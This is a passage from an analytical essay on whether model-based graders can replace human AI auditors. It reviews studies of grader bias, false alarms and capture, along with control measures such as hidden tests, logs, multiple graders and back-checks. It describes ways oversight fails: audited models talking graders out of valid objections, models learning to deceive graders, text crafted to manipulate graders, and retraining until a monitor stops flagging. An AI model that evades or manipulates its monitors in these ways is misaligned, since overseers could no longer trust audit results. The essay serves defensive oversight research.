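The chance of seeing no failures falls to 5 per cent when the true failure rate, r, is about 11 per cent, so the result is compatible with any true rate up to that level. Even at a true rate of 12 per cent, about one experiment in 24 would produce no failures. The replies probably did some harm, but the experiment cannot show how much. The post also doesn't give the number of cases that had the reminder. If half of the 125 cases with a reply had it, the fall from 12 to 4 per cent would be about five cases, which could be chance.

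Some of the changed verdicts may also have been defensible. An auditor can have a good reason to accept an argument that contains no new facts, for example if the auditor had misread the policy, and the post acknowledges that it is difficult to separate justified changes from unjustified ones. With those reservations, the result resembles what Kwak calls cultural capture, because the auditor found the problem and then adopted the inspected party's view of how much it mattered.

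### Detailed records and false alarms

AI agents often include a record of what they checked with their answers. An agent, or a developer preparing for an audit, could pad this record to impress a grader. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that padding had the opposite effect.

They gave five graders 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant. In one, the user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service at a low price. The correct version recommended a suitable restaurant, and the flawed version recommended one that was too expensive. The graders always saw a set of customer reviews, including one that exposed the error. Chen and colleagues varied the record attached to the recommendation and collected 4,551 usable judgments. These are the average results when the reviews did not name the restaurant they described:

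| Record attached to the recommendation | Flawed work rejected | Correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% |
| Detailed account of each check | 100% | 60% |
| Detailed account with an explicit claim of verification, false for flawed work | 100% | 60% |

A grader that rejects more work may be better at spotting errors or merely more suspicious. Chen and colleagues separated the two with signal detection theory, which describes any detector by two numbers:

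d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of flawed work that the grader rejects, F is the share of correct work that it rejects, and z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A higher d′ means the grader distinguishes correct work from flawed work more reliably. A lower c means it rejects work more readily. With a detailed record instead of none, d′ changed little, from 2.42 to 2.66, while c fell from −0.94 to −1.59. The graders' accuracy dropped from 80 to 70 per cent almost entirely because they rejected work more readily.

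Labelling each review with its restaurant's name reduced false alarms considerably, but in three of the five graders they still rose as the records grew more detailed. Without the labels, the worst grader, a Qwen model, rejected 58 per cent of correct work when given no record and 96 per cent when given the most detailed one. The rates for two Claude Opus models barely changed, so the problem depends heavily on which grader is used.

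False alarms can make capture easier later in the process. In 1,000 cases, half of them flawed, adding the detailed record would prevent about seven missed errors and cause 105 more false alarms. Managers facing that many wrongful rejections would want a way to overrule the grader, as Meta did with its software. People seeking exceptions would then have a reason to influence whoever grants them.

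Explanations made graders harsher in this experiment but more lenient in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, probably because the evidence differed. The restaurant's price settled the matter, and no account of careful checking could change that. The model-card cases depended on whether a known weakness was serious enough to matter, and the actor wrote its reply after the auditor had raised the objection. Most judgements about whether an AI system is safe enough to release are more like the model-card cases. Chen and colleagues also did not test errors that the evidence concealed.

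### The same verdict from different evidence

*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested graders by running them repeatedly and found that agreement between runs can be misleading. Four models graded 320 texts of the kind a personnel department might write, such as performance reviews. They judged whether each text followed instructions about length, format and tone, and explained every verdict. Each model graded each text 90 times, for a total of 115,200 judgments.

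Repeated runs gave the same verdict more than 99 per cent of the time, but the explanations varied far more. For each verdict, Shergadwala measured the share of runs that gave the most common explanation. When the instruction set a word limit, this share was only 19 per cent for performance reviews and 30 per cent for career statements. A grader might pass a text in one run because it had 185 words and in another because it had 192. At least one of those counts must be wrong, but an auditor who read only one report would see a precise figure and nothing to suggest it was unreliable.

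Inconsistent explanations are less of a problem when the judgment is subjective. A grader that finds a text "action-oriented" may cite one verb today and a different one tomorrow, and both may be good examples. Shergadwala also measured consistency, not correctness, so some verdicts may have been right despite a wrong count. The graders included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, which are old as of late 2026, and newer models may count better.

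A second run by the same grader can repeat the first run's mistake, so a back-check has to use a different method, such as counting the words with ordinary software.

Long transcripts cause a related problem. Many rules concern the order of events, for example that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice it receives. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) found that models became worse at applying such rules as the events grew farther apart and the number of rules increased. When models only labelled the events and a conventional program checked their order, even small models matched or beat the most advanced models grading alone.

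### Graders that favour their own kind

If a model rates its own answers too generously, a developer can gain an advantage by choosing its own model as the grader. This bias is hard to test for because a strong model's answers may be better and deserve the higher ratings.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoided that problem by comparing how different graders ranked the same answer. Eight models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Qwen each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers without being told who had written them. For each answer, the bias is

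average rank from the seven other graders − rank from its own author

If the other models rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is 2 places. The bias averaged 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers, including models whose answers were among the weakest. Concealing the authors' names therefore does not prevent the bias, and revealing them reduced it by about 0.09 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large.

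The bias extends to related models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four openly available families compare pairs of answers written by other models in those families. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a grader of the same family than from the others. Familiarity seems to explain much of this, since graders could predict text from their own family more easily, and controlling for that reduced the measured effect by 61 per cent.

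The order of the answers mattered even more. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the graders reversed their choice in 55 per cent of comparisons. An evaluator who always put one company's answer first could therefore change a ranking without altering the grader.

The preference varies between models and subjects. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found it in five of six graders, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost none. In an earlier study that the paper cites, the same model strongly preferred its own programming answers but marked down its own medical ones.

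These experiments concern the quality of answers, so they do not show that a Claude or GPT grader would overlook or excuse deception by a model from its own family. They are still a reason to use graders from several companies, as Petri 2.0 did.

### How people compare

Human graders also disagree, so an imperfect model may still be an improvement. The studies that used both people and models allow only limited comparisons.

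Awuni and colleagues asked three researchers to compare 400 pairs of answers, then excluded one researcher for failing quality criteria set in advance. The other two agreed on 66.5 per cent of the pairs. Where they agreed, the model panel gave the same verdict 57 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for always guessing the most common verdict. The models were poor substitutes for the researchers, who themselves disagreed too often to provide a precise standard. The panel also consisted of older open models, the largest of which were Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

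Chen and colleagues got better results on a simpler task, sorting the reasons graders gave for wrongful rejections. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.87 between two people and 0.71 to 0.76 between those people and two models. Very small models do worse at legal judgements. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, tested four of them on 49 annotated cases about rules such as the EU's AI Act. The models matched the annotations 51.5 to 69.1 per cent of the time, and changing the order of the questions could lower agreement by up to 25 points.

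None of these studies gives people and models the same AI audits and counts how many known violations each group passes. Chen and colleagues did not have people grade their restaurant tasks, and *Who Audits the Auditors?* did not test whether a human auditor would have given in to the same replies. Gujarat's back-checks measured that kind of error rate for human pollution auditors, so researchers could make the missing comparison.

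### When the developer supplies the grader

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026), an estimate produced by Anthropic's own models. Outsiders care about this figure because a company whose models do most of its research might advance faster than anyone can oversee.

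The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of work and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude grader rated the result using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the second-highest level, where AI does most of a task from general instructions and a person supervises. Claude led under 1 per cent of the work in February. In August, it did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

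Anthropic thus supplied the records, the list of tasks, the investigator and the grader, and decided what to publish. The 26 per cent figure is also sensitive to where the grader draws the line between "collaboration" and "leads". More than 90 per cent of the work was rated "collaboration" or higher, so about two thirds of all the work was rated just below "leads". If a slightly more generous grader moved a tenth of that two thirds up a level, the figure would rise from 26 to about 32 per cent.

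Anthropic might have reasons to skew the result in either direction. A high figure might impress investors or support its chief executive's call for a coordinated slowdown, while a low one might keep the company below its own warning thresholds. If Anthropic used the same grader for both months, the rise since February is more credible than the level, because a constant bias would have affected both figures.

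Asking people instead might not have produced a better estimate. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. In its May review, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR had also found in earlier research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

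Anthropic's September disclosure also covers the monitoring of its AI agents, where automated checks determine what people see. One system checks each action before an agent takes it, and in August it blocked about 0.002 per cent of more than a billion. Another reviews finished work and flags around 100,000 conversations a week. Human reviewers see only the 50 or so with the highest priority, or one in every 2,000 flagged. As with Senegalese firms left off the audit list, a serious violation that the system ranks too low may never reach a person.

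## Conditions for replacing human AI auditors with model-based graders

Replacing human auditors with model-based graders would go further than using software to choose what the auditors read, because the graders would also judge whether another model is safe.

### The case for replacement

The most common argument for automating audits is volume. Route Fifty's *AI auditing AI* (2025) argues that people cannot realistically keep up with the scale and complexity of today's AI. Human inspections are also periodic. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* points out that filings, complaints and transactions accumulate between a financial regulator's examinations. AI could read them as they arrive and direct examiners to emerging problems.

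An evaluator can also cheaply apply the same grader and rubric to both last year's transcripts and this year's, although the grader may repeat the same mistake each time. A developer cannot sway a grader with a bribe or a job offer, but it can still offer either to the people who run the grader.

*Oversight Assistants*, an essay by a co-founder of Transluce, argues that human-led oversight will fail as AI errors become harder to detect, and proposes specialised models for the work. Cases where a coding assistant inserts malware are hard to find but easy to confirm, so developers of these specialised models can train them on many confirmed examples. In one project, a small model trained to describe what individual neurons respond to did better than the much larger GPT-4. If small models are good enough, organisations that don't build advanced AI could run their own graders, without a developer's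 conflict of interest. But a description of a neuron can be tested against the neuron's activity, and no comparable measurement exists for whether a model is safe. Easy confirmation also helps only when the grader reports a violation, because a report of no violations gives reviewers no specific case to check.

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI to take over much of the work of complying with rules, such as running safety evaluations and reporting incidents. Legislators who fear regulating too early could therefore pass a law that takes effect only once a tool can check compliance cheaply. Their example is a law against the unauthorised export of models that could help a novice to engineer a pathogen. It would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce found a tool that missed at most 1 per cent of the models covered, wrongly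 flagged at most 1 per cent of the others, and cost no more than $10,000 per evaluation.

They also want regulators to automate alongside firms. A firm's AI system could then request guidance from the regulator's system and receive it almost at once. Without automation, officials who read everything themselves would soon fall behind firms that write their filings by machine.

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests rewarding firms that use an approved tool, perhaps with fewer inspections, and withholding the reward from any firm that manipulates the tool. But fewer inspections would make manipulation harder to detect. The paper acknowledges that many governance tasks should remain exclusively human. It also recommends having several competing vendors, mainly to keep prices down.

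### Shared failure

Suppose 100 inspectors each carry out 100 audits, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being captured and passing every violation. If one grader with the same chance of capture carries out all 10,000 audits instead, and violations are spread evenly, the expected number of false passes is the same, but the range of outcomes is much wider. With the inspectors, capture will usually let through a few per cent of violations. With the single grader, there is a 95 per cent chance that no violations pass because of capture and a 5 per cent chance that all of them do.

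| | 100 independent inspectors | One grader |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of audits under capture | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that capture affects no audit | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance that it affects more than a tenth of audits | about 1% | 5% |
| Chance that it affects every audit | practically zero | 5% |

The single grader is worse than 100 inspectors if society can cope with a few unsafe models but not with a whole generation of them. It may be better if one dangerous release is enough for a catastrophe, because there is a 99.4 per cent chance that at least one of the 100 inspectors is captured, and a developer that can choose its inspector will look for that one. If a lottery assigns the inspector, the developer's chance of getting a captured one falls back to 5 per cent.

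Some of the assumptions favour human auditors and others favour the grader. Human auditors share employers, training and friends, so their failures are not fully independent. The 5 per cent risk assumed for the grader is probably too low, because a developer gains far more by corrupting the grader's operator than by corrupting one inspector. If the grader's risk were 10 per cent, the expected number of false passes would double.

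Captured inspectors are also easier to spot than faulty graders, because their colleagues' results provide a comparison. But once someone finds a fault in a grader, evaluators can run a corrected version on every stored transcript, whereas a pollution regulator cannot repeat last year's factory visits. Regrading helps less if the developer has already released the model for anyone to download.

### When more monitoring does not reduce harm

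A grader can also fail because the developer adapts to it. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models a regulator and a firm that can redesign its violations. In the model, the regulator commits to a detection technology, and the firm then chooses whether to do harm. If the firm is caught and penalised, it can stop or pay for a redesign, which the regulator then has to detect afresh. Penalties are capped, so the regulator cannot raise them until every firm complies.

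The model has three possible outcomes. As a simplified example, suppose a violation earns the firm 10 a month, the penalty is 30 and a redesign costs 20.

| Time the regulator needs to detect a violation | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | Complies, because the penalty exceeds the profit |
| 3 to 5 months | Violates until caught, then stops, because a redesign would earn less than the 50 it costs in redesign and penalty |
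| Over 5 months | Redesigns after every penalty |

A regulator that cuts its detection time from 12 months to 6 has twice as many cases a year, but the harm continues all year. Harm falls only when detection takes less than five months. If the firm uses AI to cut the cost of a redesign from 20 to 5, the regulator must detect violations within three and a half months to stop the redesigns.

In the paper's general version, more AI monitoring can likewise add enforcement work without reducing total harm, until investment passes a threshold, which is higher when the firm also uses AI. The paper is theoretical, so it does not establish where the threshold lies for AI auditing. The firm in the paper chooses to do harm, whereas an AI developer may not know that its model misbehaves. A developer could still produce the same cycle by retraining a model until the grader stops flagging it, if the retraining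 only teaches the model a form of deception that the rubric does not describe.

*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a law article with a similar framework, adds that enforcement depends on how quickly agencies learn to recognise new patterns of conduct. An evaluator that runs an old rubric on ten times as many transcripts has therefore probably misspent its money.

Jin and colleagues also find that when people with limited time review what the AI flags, false alarms matter as much as the intensity of detection. Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain violations. A grader flags 19 of them, along with 10 per cent of the clean transcripts, which makes 117 flags. Reviewers who have time for 60, picked at random, will see about 10 of the violations. If the grader flagged all 20 violations, reviewers would still see only about 10. If it flagged the original 19 but only 2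 per cent of the clean transcripts, there would be about 39 flags, and reviewers would see all 19 violations.

### Who runs the grader

The developer should not choose or run the grader, for the same reason that Gujarat's factories should not have chosen their auditors. The main drawback of an outside operator is that it needs access to the developer's secrets. According to *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, developers will not let evaluators examine a model's internal computations, where they might find abilities that ordinary tests miss. The paper proposes secure hardware that would give evaluators the signals they need without revealing the model.

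*Auditor in a box* describes a prototype of a related scheme, in which an openly available model runs in a sealed part of a processor that neither side can inspect. Both sides first sign a plan that fixes the data, the prompts and the permitted output, which can be as little as one yes or no. The hardware then certifies that exactly the agreed program ran.

A yes-or-no answer protects trade secrets, but it prevents the evaluator from following up on a surprising result. The sealed grader can also check only what the developer sends, so it could correctly clear one training run and miss a problem in another. The post therefore calls for human evaluators to return periodically to check that the grader is still connected to the right systems and to look for new questions. The prototype is not secure, because anyone can sign in to the demonstration as both parties.

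An independent operator also becomes a target for corruption. Georgetown Law's *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy* (2026) proposes a new office to monitor the enforcers themselves. For AI audits, such an office would have to compete with developers and evaluators for the same few experts.

### Hidden tests and recorded changes

Volkswagen's engineers could design cars to pass a published emissions test, and AI developers can do the same with their models, so evaluators need tests that developers have not seen and that change over time. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a way to keep tests secret while letting users check whether the model they are using is the one that passed. Auditors would share their test code and data only with regulators, run the tests in secure hardware and publish certified results.

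The grader also needs protection from the model it audits. A reader commenting on *Oversight Assistants* warns that a capable model could learn to deceive the grader, especially if developers also use the grader in training. Using the grader only for audits gives the model less to learn from, but the developer then can't use it to help improve the model.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outsiders cannot criticise a test they have never seen, which gives its designer more discretion, and scores from different tests are hard to compare. Evaluators can limit both problems by publishing retired tests and keeping a small secret set unchanged from year to year.

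Changes to the grader should leave a record, because a new threshold can alter many verdicts at once. The *Auditor in a box* prototype keeps a log of plans, signatures, verdicts and appeals that users can add to but not edit, and leaves out the private data. A useful log for a grader would also include the reason for each change to the rubric or threshold, and the verdicts on a fixed set of transcripts before and after the change. Logging takes little effort, but the Texas smog records showed that somebody also has to read the log.

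### When a grader may change its mind

*Who Audits the Auditors?* finds that a grader sometimes dropped a sound objection after the audited model gave an explanation, and considers a rule to prevent this. Once the grader objects that a requirement lacks support, it could approve the case only if the audited side supplies evidence that meets the requirement, or if the grader withdraws the requirement and explains why.

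The rule may be too strict, because its writers would have to foresee every situation. It is also unclear whether a new analysis of old facts counts as new evidence. The second part of the rule lets a grader correct its own misreading of the policy, but a persuasive developer could exploit this provision. Sending every withdrawn requirement to a person who has not read the developer's reply would help, but it would cause delays.

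*Auditor in a box* describes a similar appeals process for false alarms. The flagged party can correct an error in the data or propose a second question whose answer would clear it, for instance by showing that what looked like a public figure's name is an internal product name. According to the post, this should settle basically any dispute, because only a wrongly flagged party will have such evidence. That is plausible for disputes about facts, but less so when both sides know a model has a weakness and disagree about whether it is serious enough to delay a release.

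### Graders from different developers

Using several graders reduces models' bias toward their own answers, and it protects against shared failure if the graders fail for different reasons. If three graders each miss a given violation 5 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority will miss it only 0.7 per cent of the time. But if 2 of those 5 percentage points come from a weakness that all three share, such as one caused by similar training data, the majority misses it 2.3 per cent of the time, and adding more graders cannot bring the rate below 2 per cent.

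*Auditor in a box* suggests choosing one of several models at random for each run. Text designed to manipulate the grader would then have to work on every model, which is much harder than manipulating a single known one.

Three graders cost roughly three times as much to run as one. An evaluator that sends OpenAI's internal transcripts to a Google or Anthropic model may also reveal OpenAI's secrets to a competitor. Openly available models run on the evaluator's own machines avoid this, but they may be less capable.

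### Back-checks and the shortage of known violations

Human back-checks are the most direct protection against a bad grader. Suppose a grader passes 4 per cent of the transcripts that contain violations. If people recheck n randomly chosen violating transcripts and make no mistakes, the chance that they find at least one false pass is

1 − (1 − 0.04)ⁿ

This reaches 95 per cent at n = 74. For a grader that misses only 1 per cent, the number is 299.

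All 74 transcripts to be rechecked must contain violations, and nobody knows in advance which transcripts do. Those the grader flagged are no help, because they can't reveal violations it passed. If one transcript in 100 contains a violation, people have to read about 7,400 random transcripts to find 74. At 20 minutes each, that takes nearly 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work for one person. If violations occur in one transcript in 1,000, it takes ten times as long. If readers recognise only half the violations that the grader passed, the number of violations needed rises from 74 to 149.

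Evaluators can save time by planting violations, much as undercover reporters took a polluting car to Mexico City's test centres. They can then measure how often the grader catches planted violations, but these may be more obvious than real ones. Evaluators can also use a model to search for violations. *Oversight Assistants* describes searches through more than 40 million tokens that found harmful behaviour such as reinforcing users' delusions, but another model judged what counted as harmful. A collection built this way will contain few of the violations that models fail to recognise, which a back-check needs most.

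Part of the sample therefore has to be random, even though reviewers will find nothing in most of it. The rest can concentrate on transcripts where a violation would do the most damage. Checking also has to continue, because last year's 74 transcripts are weak evidence about a grader with a new rubric. *Dynamic Monitoring* (2026), a theoretical paper on enforcement, assumes that the conditions being monitored keep changing, so the overseer can never learn the truth once and stop checking.

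The same arithmetic is a problem for O'Keefe and Frazier's proposed law. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a tool misses no more than 1 per cent of dangerous models, the Secretary of Commerce would have to test it on 299 models known to be dangerous, and it would have to catch every one. There should never be that many models that can help a novice engineer a pathogen, so officials would have to test the tool on harmless substitutes and hope that it did as well on dangerous models.

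### Keeping a person in the loop

The usual compromise is to let AI do the reading and a person make the decision. Route Fifty, for instance, recommends keeping human judgement as "the final arbiter". Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies based on some version of this idea. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

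Green argues that most research contradicts the assumption behind human oversight, which is that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. People tend to miss problems that an automated system did not flag, and to follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Training reduces this tendency but does not remove it. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overruled risk scores, but typically in harmful ways, such as detaining defendants the algorithm had recommended for release. Explanations can make matters worse by increasing trust in wrong advice.

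Green's second objection is that human oversight shifts blame onto the overseers. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the software companies blamed the investigators, even though the chief and the companies were responsible for using an unreliable system. A junior reviewer who signs off on a grader's verdicts could be blamed in the same way, and would also be one more person for a developer to influence.

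In *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for a US federal advisory body, Karanicolas (2024) likewise calls having a human in the loop "unsatisfactory" because the human's review is not always meaningful.

Some of the evidence is positive. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many errors made by an algorithm that scores reports of child neglect. Green also cites studies in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's advice.

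Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can check at the time. A grader that reports an agent for using a stolen password can cite the line in the transcript where this happened, so people should be better at confirming a grader's objections than Green's examples suggest. They are likely to be much worse at noticing problems the grader missed. A person who approves a clean report after reading the grader's summary therefore adds little protection, and would be more useful doing back-checks, reading raw transcripts without knowing the grader's verdict.

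Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then obtain public approval before using it. For a grader, that evidence could come from a test in which human auditors working alone, the grader alone, and people who see the grader's verdict first all review the same planted violations. If the grader alone missed no more than the human auditors, that would support replacing the auditors for those kinds of violation. If people who saw the verdict did no better than the grader alone, it would not be worth paying them to approve its verdicts.

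Karanicolas adds that agencies must be willing to retire systems that don't deliver adequate results. An agency that has dismissed its human auditors will find that difficult, so agencies need to keep enough auditors with current skills to take the work back. Doing the back-checks would maintain those skills.
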